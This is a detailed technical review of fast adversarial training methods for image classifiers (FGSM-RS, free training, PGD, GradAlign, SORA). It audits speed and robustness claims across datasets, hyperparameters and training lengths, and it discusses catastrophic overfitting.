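PGD-7 was 4.6 points more robust than FGSM-RS, but its clean accuracy was 1.4 points lower and it took 5.7 times as long to train. So in the original paper, fast training did not match multi-step training when both used the same recipe. It matched only the older PGD-7 network, whose robust accuracy of 45.80% appears in the same table. The new PGD-7 network was almost five points more robust than the old one, even though it was smaller and faced a stronger attack. Its shorter schedule probably helped, since 40 epochs leave less time for robust overfitting than 205.

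The two sets of runs together show how the ranking changes with the target. When the target falls between the results of two runs, the table gives the range of minutes in which the method must have reached it, assuming that longer runs were more robust.

| Target under PGD-50-10 | FGSM-RS | Free-8 | PGD-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 6.3 | 17.4 | 17.5 |
| 46% | 6.3 to 12.2 | 17.4 to 20.9 | 17.5 to 68.8 |
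| 50% | not reached | not reached | 17.5 to 68.8 |

At 45% the speedup of FGSM-RS over PGD-7 is 2.8. At 50% there is no speedup to report, because FGSM-RS never reached the target.

The winner also depends on the budget when training time is fixed instead of accuracy. In 12 minutes PGD-7 would complete only seven epochs, and it needed ten to reach 45%, so FGSM-RS would probably win. In 69 minutes PGD-7 wins by 4.6 points over the best FGSM-RS run. FGSM-RS could complete about 160 epochs in that time, but it tends to collapse in runs that long. The crossover must lie between these two budgets, but Wong and colleagues' numbers are not enough to locate it precisely.

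A 50% target soon stopped being demanding. A month after the fast-training paper, the same three researchers, Rice and colleagues, reported 56.8% accuracy for an early-stopped PGD network, though under a 10-step attack, which is weaker than PGD-50-10. They also found that smooth learning-rate schedules reach a lower peak robust accuracy than a schedule with one sudden cut, which suggests that PGD-7 could have done better than it did in the cyclic run.

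Some of the differences in time-to-accuracy are noise. Coleman and colleagues reran DAWNBench and similar entries and found that time-to-accuracy varied by up to 14% between runs with identical settings, almost entirely because the number of epochs needed varied. By that standard, free training and PGD-7 are tied at 17.44 and 17.49 minutes, and the gap between 6.34 and 17.49 minutes is real. They measured ordinary training, and adversarial training could well vary more.

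### The same audit on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues compared FGSM-RS only with free training. They trained a ResNet-50 with each method on a machine with four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs and measured robust accuracy under PGD-50-10.

| Radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Hours, single precision | Hours, mixed precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | FGSM-RS | 60.90% | 43.43% | 14.59 | 12.14 |
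| 2/255 | Free-4 | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.20 | 38.76 |
| 4/255 | FGSM-RS | 55.45% | 30.18% | 14.59 | 12.14 |
| 4/255 | Free-4 | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.20 | 38.76 |

The headline comparison is 12.14 hours for fast training against 52.20 for free training, a speedup of 4.3. But the fast time is for mixed precision (16-bit arithmetic for most operations and 32-bit for the rest), and the free time is for single precision. The speedup is 3.2 with both in mixed precision and 3.6 with both in single precision. Wong and colleagues acknowledge in the text that mixed precision would also help free training, and they report its mixed-precision time, 38.76 hours.

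Almost all of the remaining factor of 3.2 comes from the number of passes. FGSM-RS trained for 15 epochs with two passes each, or 30 passes per image, while free training made 92, about 3.1 times as many. The average pass over the training set took 24 minutes in the FGSM run and 25 in the free run.

That near-equality is surprising because the FGSM recipe included progressive resizing, which moves from small images to larger ones. Six of the 15 epochs used images resized to 160 pixels, six used 352 pixels and three used whole images. The small images saved time, but the last phase offset most of the savings, since each of its passes took 48 minutes, nearly twice as long as a pass of free training. If resizing helped, it did so by letting the network learn in fewer epochs or by showing it larger images near the end, since it hardly shortened the average pass.

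Resizing may also make the result less reliable. Coleman and colleagues reran the leading DAWNBench entries for ImageNet five times each. An entry that used progressive resizing on one machine reached the target accuracy in four of the five runs, and its four-machine version did so in three. The effect is not consistent, since the 8-machine and 16-machine versions reached the target in all five. Wong and colleagues do not report the spread for their ImageNet runs.

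#### What the FGSM network gave up

The FGSM and free networks have similar robust accuracy, but the FGSM network's clean accuracy is lower by 3.5 points at 2/255 and 5.0 points at 4/255. On CIFAR-10 with the fast recipe, free training instead had the lower clean accuracy, by 5.4 points. Similar robust accuracy is not very informative when clean accuracies differ this much, because a method can usually trade some of one for the other, as free training does through $m$.

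The headline result also uses the smaller radius, 2/255, and a reviewer of the free training paper had already objected that this was too small to reflect a model's robustness. FGSM-RS is faster, but at 4/255 free training is 0.9 points more accurate under attack and 5.0 points more accurate on clean images.

#### Free training with the full fast recipe

Wong and colleagues also tried free training with every element of the ImageNet recipe, including the cyclic schedule, the resizing and the removal of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) from the batch-normalisation layers. They used three replays per minibatch at a radius of 4/255. Robust accuracy was 22.25% with 15 passes per image and 27.81% with 30 passes, the same compute as FGSM-RS. FGSM-RS reached 30.18%, and free training with its own 92-pass recipe reached 31.08%.

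At equal compute, FGSM-RS was ahead by 2.4 points. This is the cleanest compute-matched comparison in the paper, but it has two weaknesses. First, Wong and colleagues ran free training with the settings they had chosen for FGSM-RS, and warned that they had not tuned them for free training. On CIFAR-10, where they did tune each method, the best maximum learning rate for free training was 0.04, a fifth of the 0.2 that suited FGSM-RS and PGD-7. Second, the clean accuracies they report are suspect. They are identical to two decimal places for the 15-pass and 30-pass runs at both step sizes, so one set is probably a copying error.

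#### The missing multi-step baseline

Neither team ran PGD training with the fast recipe on ImageNet, so the algorithm's speedup can't be separated from the recipe's there as it can on CIFAR-10. The closest evidence is a PGD-2 network that Shafahi and colleagues trained at a radius of 4/255. It had 64.13% clean accuracy and 36.35% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 55.45% and 30.28% for FGSM-RS under a similar attack with one restart. Training the PGD-2 network took 10,435 minutes (174 hours) on four P100 GPUs. Shafahi and colleagues' free training run took 50 hours on the same machine, and Wong and colleagues' rerun took 52 hours on theirs, so the two machines were about equally fast in single precision.

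FGSM-RS was therefore about 12 times faster than PGD-2 in single precision, but its robust accuracy was six points lower and its clean accuracy nearly nine points lower. Based on pass count, PGD-2 takes only 1.5 times as long per epoch as FGSM-RS, so with the fast recipe it should finish in about 18 hours in mixed precision. The recipe would then account for most of the speedup. The published runs don't show how robust that 18-hour network would be.

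Shafahi and colleagues nearly closed the gap in a different way, by using a much larger network. Free training of a ResNet-152 reached 36.04% at the same radius, almost level with PGD-2 on a ResNet-50. It took about 120 hours, which is 2.4 times as long as free training of the ResNet-50 but 30% less than PGD-2 took. However, the ResNet-152 needs more compute for each prediction, and PGD-2 would presumably gain from a larger network too.

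### The case for counting the recipe

In their paper, Wong and colleagues present the cyclic schedule and half precision as a contribution alongside the random start, and the decomposition above uses only numbers they published. In the notes that accompany their code, *Fast adversarial training using FGSM* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2019), they urge people who prefer PGD training to adopt the recipe anyway, pointing out that it cuts PGD training on CIFAR-10 from about 3.5 days to just over an hour with a few extra lines of code.

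The fast recipe is arguably the more useful of the paper's two ideas. Before 2020, researchers who wanted a robust network spent days on a schedule that also harmed robustness, and the recipe fixed both problems for PGD-7. It also did not harm generalisation, at least in ordinary training. Coleman and colleagues collected 2,864 new photographs from Flickr to test networks trained for speed, and the networks did about as well as a standard ResNet-50.

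How a method responds to a training recipe is also a property of the method. FGSM-RS can learn in 15 epochs with a high learning rate, and free training apparently cannot. So the 2.8-fold difference in total time matters to an engineer choosing between them, even though one FGSM epoch takes twice as many passes as one free epoch.

The two benchmark competitions that Coleman and colleagues studied made this choice differently. DAWNBench let entrants change the network, the precision and the image size, so it measured how fast anyone could reach a target by any means. MLPerf, which followed it in 2018, fixed the network and the optimisation algorithm, so a speedup could be attributed to hardware and software. The 6-minute result is of the DAWNBench kind. It is good evidence of how quickly a network can be trained to 45% robust accuracy, but poor evidence of how much faster a single-step attack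 is than a multi-step one.

The MNIST results support the stronger claim, that fast training is as effective as PGD training. Wong and colleagues trained small networks at a radius of 0.3 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), and robust accuracy was 88.77% for FGSM-RS and 89.90% for 40-step PGD. Formal verification of the same networks at a radius of 0.1 gave exact robust accuracies of 96.8% and 96.7%, respectively. On CIFAR-10, the claim holds only against the old PGD-7 network, which is the baseline used in the code notes. They list 46.06% for FGSM in 12 minutes next to 45.80% for PGD in 4,966 minutes, but omit the 50.69% that PGD-7 reached in 68.8 minutes.

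The numbers are the same in the final version of Wong and colleagues' paper, published at the ICLR conference in 2020, and the abstract on the ICLR website gives the same training times. The code notes differ from the paper in one figure, giving 86.06% clean accuracy for the CIFAR-10 FGSM network where the paper gives 83.81%. The paper's figure is safer to cite because it appears with the robust accuracy and training time for the same step size.

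## Tuning every method: attack radius, step size, network and random seed

Most of the results so far come from CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, a PreAct ResNet-18, a step size of 10/255 and a short cyclic schedule. FGSM-RS works well in this setting because Wong and colleagues tuned it there. PGD-AT with seven or ten steps still gives sensible results when these conditions change, but changing one of them can reduce the robust accuracy of FGSM-RS from 45% to zero. A comparison at one setting is therefore weak evidence about how the methods compare at any other.

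### Step size and starting point

Wong and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network from different starting perturbations and with different step sizes, and measured robust accuracy under PGD-50-10.

| Starting perturbation | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Zero, with early stopping | 8/255 | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Left over from the previous minibatch | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
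| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Random, with early stopping | 16/255 | 70.93% | 40.38% |

Increasing the step size from 8/255 to 10/255 raised robust accuracy by two points, but increasing it to 16/255 reduced robust accuracy to zero. Early stopping, which ends the run when robust accuracy collapses, restored it to about 40% but lowered clean accuracy by 14 or 15 points.

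Andriushchenko and Flammarion derived a formula that explains most of this pattern. For a uniform random start and a step of $\alpha$ between 0 and $2\varepsilon$, the mean squared change to a pixel value after clipping is

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}.$$

At a radius of 8/255 with a random start, steps of 8/255, 10/255 and 16/255 change each pixel value by a root-mean-square average of 6.5/255, 7.1/255 and 8/255. A step of 16/255 moves every pixel value to the edge of the radius regardless of its starting point, so the random start no longer shortens the perturbation and the run collapses as plain FGSM does. Longer perturbations make FGSM's linear approximation less accurate, which is why plain FGSM matched FGSM-RS when plain FGSM used a step of 7/255 but reached only 36.35% robust accuracy with the full 8/255 step, even with early stopping.

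A short step is not a good solution either, because it weakens the training attack. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, found that longer steps raise robust accuracy until the run collapses. When they trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM-RS, the run collapsed with a step of 14/255 but not with 10/255. The best step is therefore close to the longest one that avoids collapse.

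The largest safe step size also depends on the images. Huang and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by the average size of their pixel gradients during an FGSM-RS run. They then trained new networks for the same number of iterations on only the images with the smallest gradients or only those with the largest. None of these networks collapsed at a step size of 10/255, but as the step size increased, the networks trained on images with large gradients collapsed first. A step size tuned on CIFAR-10 may be too large for a dataset whose images produce larger gradients. Huang and colleagues' method, ATAS, gives each image its own step size, which is smaller where the gradient is large.

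### The radius sweep

To find where each method stops working, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained CIFAR-10 networks at radii from 1/255 to 16/255 in steps of 1/255, with five random seeds per radius, and attacked each network at the radius used to train it. All the methods did about equally well up to 6/255, but plain FGSM failed beyond that. FGSM-RS, with its step fixed at 1.25 times the radius, worked up to 9/255, just above the usual benchmark radius of 8/255, and had 0% robust accuracy at 10/255.

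The table gives the accuracies at two radii, without early stopping. Each robust accuracy is under PGD-50-10, with the standard deviation over seeds.

| Method | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 84.32% | 45.10 ± 0.56% | 72.18% | 0.00 ± 0.00% |
| Free-8 | 77.92% | 45.90 ± 0.98% | 48.10% | 0.00 ± 0.00% |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58 ± 0.24% | 58.46% | 28.88 ± 0.70% |
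| PGD-2 | 82.15% | 48.43 ± 0.40% | 68.65% | 9.92 ± 14.00% |
| PGD-10 | 81.88% | 50.04 ± 0.79% | 60.28% | 33.24 ± 0.52% |

Two attack steps are not enough to prevent collapse at 16/255. The PGD-2 standard deviation is larger than the mean, which suggests that some runs collapsed and others did not. These numbers are consistent with about two of the five runs avoiding collapse. PGD-10 gave nearly the same result in every run.

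Early stopping narrows the gap between FGSM-RS and PGD-10 at 16/255 but doesn't close it. With early stopping, FGSM-RS reached 22.24% and PGD-10 reached 30.65%. Oddly, PGD-10 did better without it (33.24%), so the gap is about eight points if both methods stop early and eleven if each uses its better setting.

The safe range depends on the dataset. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the methods agree only up to a radius of 4/255. At 8/255, FGSM-RS had 0.00% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of zero, and PGD-10 had 52.08%. Free training averaged 43.16%, but its standard deviation was 12.3 points in robust accuracy and 28.4 in clean accuracy.

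On ImageNet, the random start seems to have reduced robustness. Plain FGSM did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, and its robust accuracy at 6/255 was 20.6%. FGSM-RS collapsed at 6/255 after about three epochs and ended at 0.1%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat the ImageNet runs over several seeds because of the compute needed, so chance could have produced this result.

### Gradient alignment and GradAlign

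Andriushchenko and Flammarion define gradient alignment as the cosine in the GradAlign penalty, averaged over images. In the plain FGSM run that collapsed around epoch 23, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

Gradient alignment is high at the start of training. "Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" proves that it is at least 0.5 for a one-layer convolutional network with random weights and very many filters, and reports a measured value of 0.85 for a ResNet-18. Alignment can then collapse during training. The paper reproduces this collapse in a network with only four filters, trained with FGSM at 10/255. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies pixel noise, and its weights kept growing. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks the filters responsible could not be identified, so the paper proposes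 a remedy that does not depend on finding them.

GradAlign penalises low gradient alignment during training. It prevented collapse at every radius tested, including 24/255 and 32/255, although clean accuracy at 32/255 was only 23%. At 16/255 it brought FGSM training to within 4.4 points of PGD-10.

At the standard radius of 8/255, PGD-2 was 0.9 points more robust than GradAlign in roughly half the time. GradAlign takes about three times as long as FGSM training, while PGD-2 takes about 1.5 times as long by pass count. GradAlign is useful at radii where PGD-2 collapses, and the two can be combined there. PGD-2 with GradAlign reached 29.80% at 16/255, with a standard deviation of 0.42 points. Adding the GradAlign penalty to PGD-2 at 8/255 brought no gain.

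On CIFAR-10 the best penalty weight rose from 0.2 at an attack radius of 8/255 to 2.0 at 16/255, where some runs with small weights collapsed. A fairly wide range of weights still worked at 16/255, since any value from 0.25 to 4 gave at least 26% robust accuracy.

### The network and the random seed

Changing the network alone can make FGSM-RS fail. Teymourian and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs at 8/255, with three seeds each, and measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack. For free training, they made ten passes through the data and replayed each minibatch eight times.

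| Method | PreAct ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | SENet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 42.48 ± 0.23% | 14.15 ± 20.01% | 27.49 ± 19.44% | 0.00 ± 0.00% |
| Free-8 | 42.23 ± 0.13% | 42.10 ± 0.39% | 42.09 ± 0.41% | 44.28 ± 0.03% |
| N-FGSM | 43.95 ± 0.23% | 43.96 ± 0.31% | 43.93 ± 0.23% | 45.26 ± 0.19% |
| PGD-10 | 46.15 ± 0.19% | 46.46 ± 0.17% | 46.42 ± 0.47% | 47.17 ± 0.61% |

FGSM-RS is reliable on a PreAct ResNet-18 but not on a ResNet-18, although the two networks differ mainly in the order of their layers. It seems to have collapsed in two of three runs on the ResNet-18 and in one of three on the SENet-18. One run at about 42% and two at zero would give exactly the 14.15 ± 20.01% reported for the ResNet-18, and two runs at about 41% and one at zero would give exactly the 27.49 ± 19.44% reported for the SENet-18. A researcher who trained a single network might therefore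 report either that FGSM-RS matches free training or that it fails completely.

Free training, the older method, did not collapse on any of the four networks on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it scored between 19.3% and 21.0% on the same four networks, while FGSM-RS scored 5.71% on SENet-18 and 0.00% on the others. The speed advantage of FGSM-RS in the previous section therefore depends partly on using a network that suits it.

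Averages over seeds are useful only if they include the failed runs. For AAER, a single-step method that penalises training examples on which the attack has lowered the loss, Teymourian and colleagues report 33.03% clean accuracy on the ResNet-18 but 43.96% under AutoAttack. These averages cannot come from the same runs, because AutoAttack can only turn correct predictions into wrong ones. The AutoAttack average probably leaves out a failed run.

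### SORA: one setting for every dataset

Teymourian and colleagues argue that a method is no longer fast if it needs a new search for settings on each dataset, since that time could go into multi-step training. Their method, SORA, uses a single-step attack and adjusts the step size during training. They keep its settings the same across six datasets and the four networks above.

SORA chooses the step by treating the loss as a quadratic function along the attack direction. Let $g$ be the pixel gradient at the random start, $p$ its sign, and $g'$ the gradient after a step of $\alpha p$. The slope along $p$ is $\|g\|_1$ at the start (the sum of the absolute values of $g$) and $p^\top g'$ at the end. A quadratic loss peaks where the slope reaches zero, at a step of

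$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - p^\top g' / \|g\|_1}.$$

If the slope has halved after the step, the peak is twice as far from the starting point as the step went. When the ratio is 1 or more, the loss has no peak ahead, and SORA takes the longest step it allows. The weight update already requires a backward pass at the perturbed image, so $g'$ takes almost no extra compute. SORA uses a running average of the ratio from earlier minibatches, replaces the $\alpha$ in the numerator with a constant of 0.02 and caps $\alpha^*$ at twice the radius. It then draws a separate step for each pixel value, uniformly between zero and $\alpha^*$, and does not clip the result back into the radius.

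On CIFAR-10, $\alpha^*$ stayed at the cap for nearly the whole run, so the adaptive part of SORA had almost no effect. SORA was then essentially FGSM with a random start, random step lengths and no clipping, which is close to N-FGSM, and the two methods had nearly the same robust accuracy. On PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, the step size changed constantly.

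The table shows AutoAttack accuracy for the PreAct ResNet-18. The radius is 8/255, except on TissueMNIST (greyscale images of kidney cells), where it is 3/255.

| Dataset | FGSM-RS | GradAlign | N-FGSM | SORA | PGD-2 | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 42.48% | 42.49% | 43.95% | 43.83% | 42.30% | 46.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.00% | 20.67% | 21.75% | 21.56% | 20.72% | 22.88% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 14.95% | 14.79% | 15.77% | 15.38% | 14.79% | – |
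| ImageNet-100 | – | – | 15.52% | 18.56% | – | – |
| TissueMNIST | 0.12% | 15.51% | 48.15% | 47.06% | 46.75% | 48.56% |
| PathMNIST | 1.03% | 0.77% | 1.90% | 35.54% | 40.84% | 50.70% |

SORA was the only method in the table with two passes per minibatch that never collapsed. It also tends to have higher clean accuracy than N-FGSM, by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 points on PathMNIST. But the claim that it matches or beats the best fast methods in every setting is too strong. On a WideResNet-28-10 trained on Tiny-ImageNet, SORA reached 14.31% and N-FGSM reached 16.58%. On a SENet-18 trained on PathMNIST, SORA reached 34.76% and ELLE, which penalises curvature in the loss, reached 39.88%.

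Multi-step training kept a clear lead on PathMNIST. PGD-10 was 9 to 18 points more robust than SORA, depending on the network. PGD-2 was 3 to 9 points more robust, though it takes only one more gradient pass per minibatch than SORA.

SORA makes two passes per minibatch, the same as FGSM-RS, and its memory use grows only with minibatch size. In Teymourian and colleagues' plots, ELLE took twice as long to train as SORA and used three times the memory. ATAS needed so much memory that they could not run it on Tiny-ImageNet.

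### How unequal tuning distorts a comparison

Suppose two methods are equally good, and a researcher tries 27 settings of one and a single published setting of the other. Some of the 27 settings will suit the dataset better than others. Even if all 27 were equally good, random variation between runs would make the best score about two standard deviations higher than the average. With a standard deviation of half a point, the more heavily tuned method would appear to lead by about one point, and many published gaps between fast methods are no larger.

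The clearest documented case of a poorly tuned baseline involves YOPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues that updates the perturbation through the first layer alone. Their paper reported 38.18% robust accuracy for YOPO-3-5 and 32.51% for PGD-3. Andriushchenko and Flammarion then trained PGD-2 and reached 48.43% under a stronger attack. They attribute the difference mainly to the step size and the cyclic schedule. PGD-2 makes three gradient passes per minibatch, the same number of full passes as YOPO-3-5, so the well-tuned baseline was about ten points ahead of YOPO at nearly equal compute.

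One poorly chosen setting can weaken a baseline. With two steps of half the radius each, PGD-2 reached 45.06% from a random start and 48.43% from zero. With steps of a full radius, the random start reached 48.07%. It needs longer steps, probably because two half-radius steps from a random point often stop short of the edge of the radius, while the same steps from zero can just reach it.

Teymourian and colleagues trained their PGD-2 baseline at 8/255 with the weaker combination of a random start and steps of 4/255. SORA beat it by 1.5 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with the PreAct ResNet-18. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's correction to these settings added 3.4 points under PGD-50-10, so a better-tuned PGD-2 might well have beaten SORA.

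Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own comparison was uneven too. They tuned GradAlign's weight on the test sets, but kept FGSM-RS at the step size Wong and colleagues had recommended for a radius of 8/255, which is 1.25 times the radius. The uneven tuning cannot explain the whole gap at 16/255, where GradAlign reached at least 26% robust accuracy with every weight from 0.25 to 4 and FGSM-RS fell to zero. But the sweep tested only one recommended setting of FGSM-RS, so it doesn't show the best that single-step training can do. In Teymourian and colleagues' experiments, N-FGSM reached 29.23% at 16/255 under a 10-step attack, without a regularization penalty.

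SORA's fixed settings also came from a search, with a published grid of 27 combinations for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and PathMNIST. Teymourian and colleagues chose two of the three settings on PathMNIST because the CIFAR datasets were too easy to show differences between the candidate values. The chosen combination scored 45.56% under PGD-10 on PathMNIST, the highest of the nine combinations with the same step cap. Raising the constant from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered the score to 19.90%. The chosen combination averaged 43.56% over three seeds, two points below its search score, as one would expect after selecting the highest score.

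SORA's results are weaker on datasets that were not used in this search. On TissueMNIST, N-FGSM was more robust on all four networks. On Tiny-ImageNet, N-FGSM was ahead on three networks and 0.04 points behind on the fourth. SORA led on ImageNet-100, but with only one run of each method. Its large advantage in robustness is on PathMNIST, where Teymourian and colleagues tuned it.

They tuned the baselines on PathMNIST, and some failed at every setting tried. For N-FGSM, their best setting there raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 18.84% to 37.08%, but using it on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy from 48.73% to 39.84%. This supports their claim that no single N-FGSM setting suits both datasets. The search for GradAlign is less convincing. They tried weights from 0.2 to 1.0, reached at most 8.65% and concluded that no setting works, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion had needed a weight of 2.5 at the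 same radius on SVHN.

Teymourian and colleagues say they spent at least as much time tuning many of the baselines as tuning SORA. Equal time is a reasonable standard if every method also gets the same number of trial runs, a search range wide enough to contain its best setting, and validation images that are not used in the final test.

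## Choosing how long to train

Training length is a setting like the step size, and its best value differs between methods. Short runs favour methods that learn quickly. In long runs, FGSM-RS can collapse, and every method, including PGD-AT, gradually loses robustness on test images. The ranking of two methods can therefore differ between short and long runs.

### Short runs

To find the shortest useful run of each method on CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues scaled the cyclic learning-rate schedule to each length they tried. Each point on their curves is therefore a finished run, not a checkpoint from a longer one. A checkpoint from halfway through a cyclic run would usually be weaker than a finished run of the same length, because the learning rate is near its peak at that point.

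The shortest training runs that reached 45% robust accuracy were 10 epochs for PGD-7, 15 for FGSM-RS and 80 for free training. PGD-7 therefore needed the fewest epochs, but FGSM-RS needed the fewest gradient passes. If each method had been trained for 15 epochs, free training would have gone through the training set fewer than two times.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave free training more epochs than the other methods, 96 against 30 on CIFAR-10 and 45 against 15 on SVHN, because they found it needed them to give comparable results. If those epochs include replays, as they probably do, 30 epochs of Free-8 would have been fewer than four passes through the data. The exception was reasonable, but the other methods all trained for the same number of epochs, which may not have been the best number for any of them.

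### How much robustness PGD-AT loses in long runs

Rice and colleagues measured robust overfitting by comparing the best checkpoint of each run with the average of its last five epochs. The table gives robust accuracy under a short PGD attack, at a radius of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets. TRADES is an alternative to PGD-AT that penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images.

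| Dataset | Method | Best checkpoint | End of training | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | PGD-AT | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 55.0% | 49.4% | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | PGD-AT | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet loss is the least certain because Rice and colleagues continued training a public network rather than training one from scratch, and its accuracy varied by about nine points over the last epochs.

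The best checkpoints in the table were chosen on the test images, which slightly inflates their robust accuracy. When the checkpoint was instead chosen on 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 training images, a PreAct ResNet-18 had 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint chosen on the test images. Early stopping on held-out images therefore recovers nearly all of the robust accuracy lost by training too long.

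Early stopping also changed the ranking of published methods. TRADES had reached 56.6% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack, which researchers took as a clear improvement on PGD-AT. With the same network and attack, PGD-AT reached 57.7% when stopped at its best epoch. The TRADES result came from an early checkpoint, so the apparent improvement was due to comparing an early-stopped method with one trained to the end.

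Rice and colleagues also tried to reduce overfitting with cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images. These gave 51.2% and 50.9% robust accuracy at the end of training, against 53.1% for early stopping alone. Larger networks were more robust but also overfitted. Only extra training data clearly improved on early stopping, raising the best checkpoint to 59.8%.

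The learning-rate schedule largely determines when the best checkpoint comes. With a schedule that cuts the rate sharply, robust accuracy peaks soon after the first cut. When Rice and colleagues moved that cut from epoch 100 to epoch 60, the best robust accuracy fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Stopping a PGD-AT run just after the earlier cut would save about 40% of the compute, so a baseline with the standard schedule overstates how much PGD-AT needs.

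A cyclic schedule reaches its best checkpoint near the end of the run, so choosing the number of epochs serves the same purpose as early stopping. That number can be too high, because both the best and the final checkpoints got worse when Rice and colleagues extended the cyclic schedule to 300 epochs.

### FGSM-RS on a long schedule

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* provides the most direct test of FGSM-RS in long runs. It trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 100 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 50 and 75, and repeated the run with 25 random seeds. Every run collapsed before epoch 70.

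The runs that collapsed before the first cut ended with poor accuracy. Those that got past it without collapsing reached higher peak robustness than FGSM-RS trained on the usual 30-epoch cyclic schedule. The short schedule therefore protects FGSM-RS from collapse but prevents it from reaching its best accuracy.

Collapse is not always permanent. In the same experiments, when two 30-epoch cyclic runs were tested once per epoch, only one seemed to collapse, around epoch 26. Tests every ten batches showed that the other run had also collapsed but had recovered within a few batches. A final checkpoint saved during such a temporary collapse would make a sound run look like a failure.

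Based on this finding, the improved method tests robust accuracy on one validation minibatch every 20 batches and switches temporarily to 10-step PGD training whenever it has dropped by more than ten points. Even plain FGSM, with no random start, recovered from several collapses when PGD training followed each one. Collapses were much rarer with the random start.

Rice and colleagues found the same weakness. When they trained for 200 epochs using FGSM-RS and sharp learning-rate cuts, the recommended step size of 10/255 led to collapse. A step size of 7/255 prevented the collapse, but the network then lost six points to robust overfitting.

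GradAlign also prevented collapse in all five training lengths that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried at a radius of 8/255, up to 200 epochs (their appendix lists 250 as the longest). Longer training slightly lowered robust accuracy and slightly raised clean accuracy, so GradAlign does not prevent robust overfitting. GradAlign takes about three times as long as FGSM training, so 200 epochs of it need about as much compute as 109 epochs of PGD-10, which is enough for PGD-AT to reach its best checkpoint on the standard schedule.

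### When collapse begins

In three separate experiments with plain FGSM at 8/255 on a ResNet-18, collapse began near epoch 20. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw it around epoch 23 of a 30-epoch run. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports it at epoch 23 of a 100-epoch run, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports it at epochs 19 to 21 with three seeds. The 15-epoch run that produced the 6-minute result ends before that point.

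Collapse comes sooner at larger radii and in larger networks. With a radius of 16/255, He and colleagues' ResNet-18 collapsed at epoch 10 and their WideResNet-28-10 collapsed at epoch 4. With a radius of 8/255, the WideResNet-28-10 collapsed at epoch 15. The researchers turned off weight decay to make collapse easier to reproduce, so the exact epochs may not carry over to other recipes.

Using more attack steps does not always prevent collapse. At a radius of 16/255, He and colleagues found that multi-step training also collapsed when each step was 12/255 or longer, however many steps they used. They also used a 7-step PGD attack to find a starting point for each FGSM step. This takes more compute than PGD-7 training, and the network still eventually collapsed.

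#### The network learns to recognise the attack

He et al. explain collapse by what they call self-fitting, in which the training attack begins to help the network. An FGSM perturbation depends on the label used to compute it, and a network can learn to recover the label from the perturbation instead of the image. To test this, they gave each training image a random label, made an FGSM perturbation for that label and counted how often the network predicted it. A normal network does so less than 10% of the time. After collapse, the share rose to about 40% for a network trained at 8/255 and to over 90% for one trained at 16/255.

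In the collapsed ResNet-18, most of the accuracy under FGSM depended on a single channel of the first layer. Removing that channel cut this accuracy from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by only 0.4 points. Accuracy under PGD stayed close to zero, so the channel explains the false robustness to FGSM but not the missing robustness to PGD. When training continued without the channel, the network regained robustness to PGD for some epochs.

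#### The weights drift

Pan studied the same event in the weights. He retrained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM and saved two sets of weights every 100 batches: the current weights $w$ and a moving average $\bar{w}$, updated after each batch by

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar{w} + 0.0005\,w.$$

Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, the current network's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network stayed at 44–46% under PGD-10. More frequent checkpoints showed that the main drop took about 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch.

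Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, $\bar{w} + \alpha(w - \bar{w})$ with $\alpha$ going from 0 to 1. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along the path. For pairs saved after the collapse, the network lost 69–77% of its PGD-10 robustness along the same path. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training does little to push them back. This fits He and colleagues' result, because a loss computed on FGSM examples cannot measure the damage once those examples are no longer hard.

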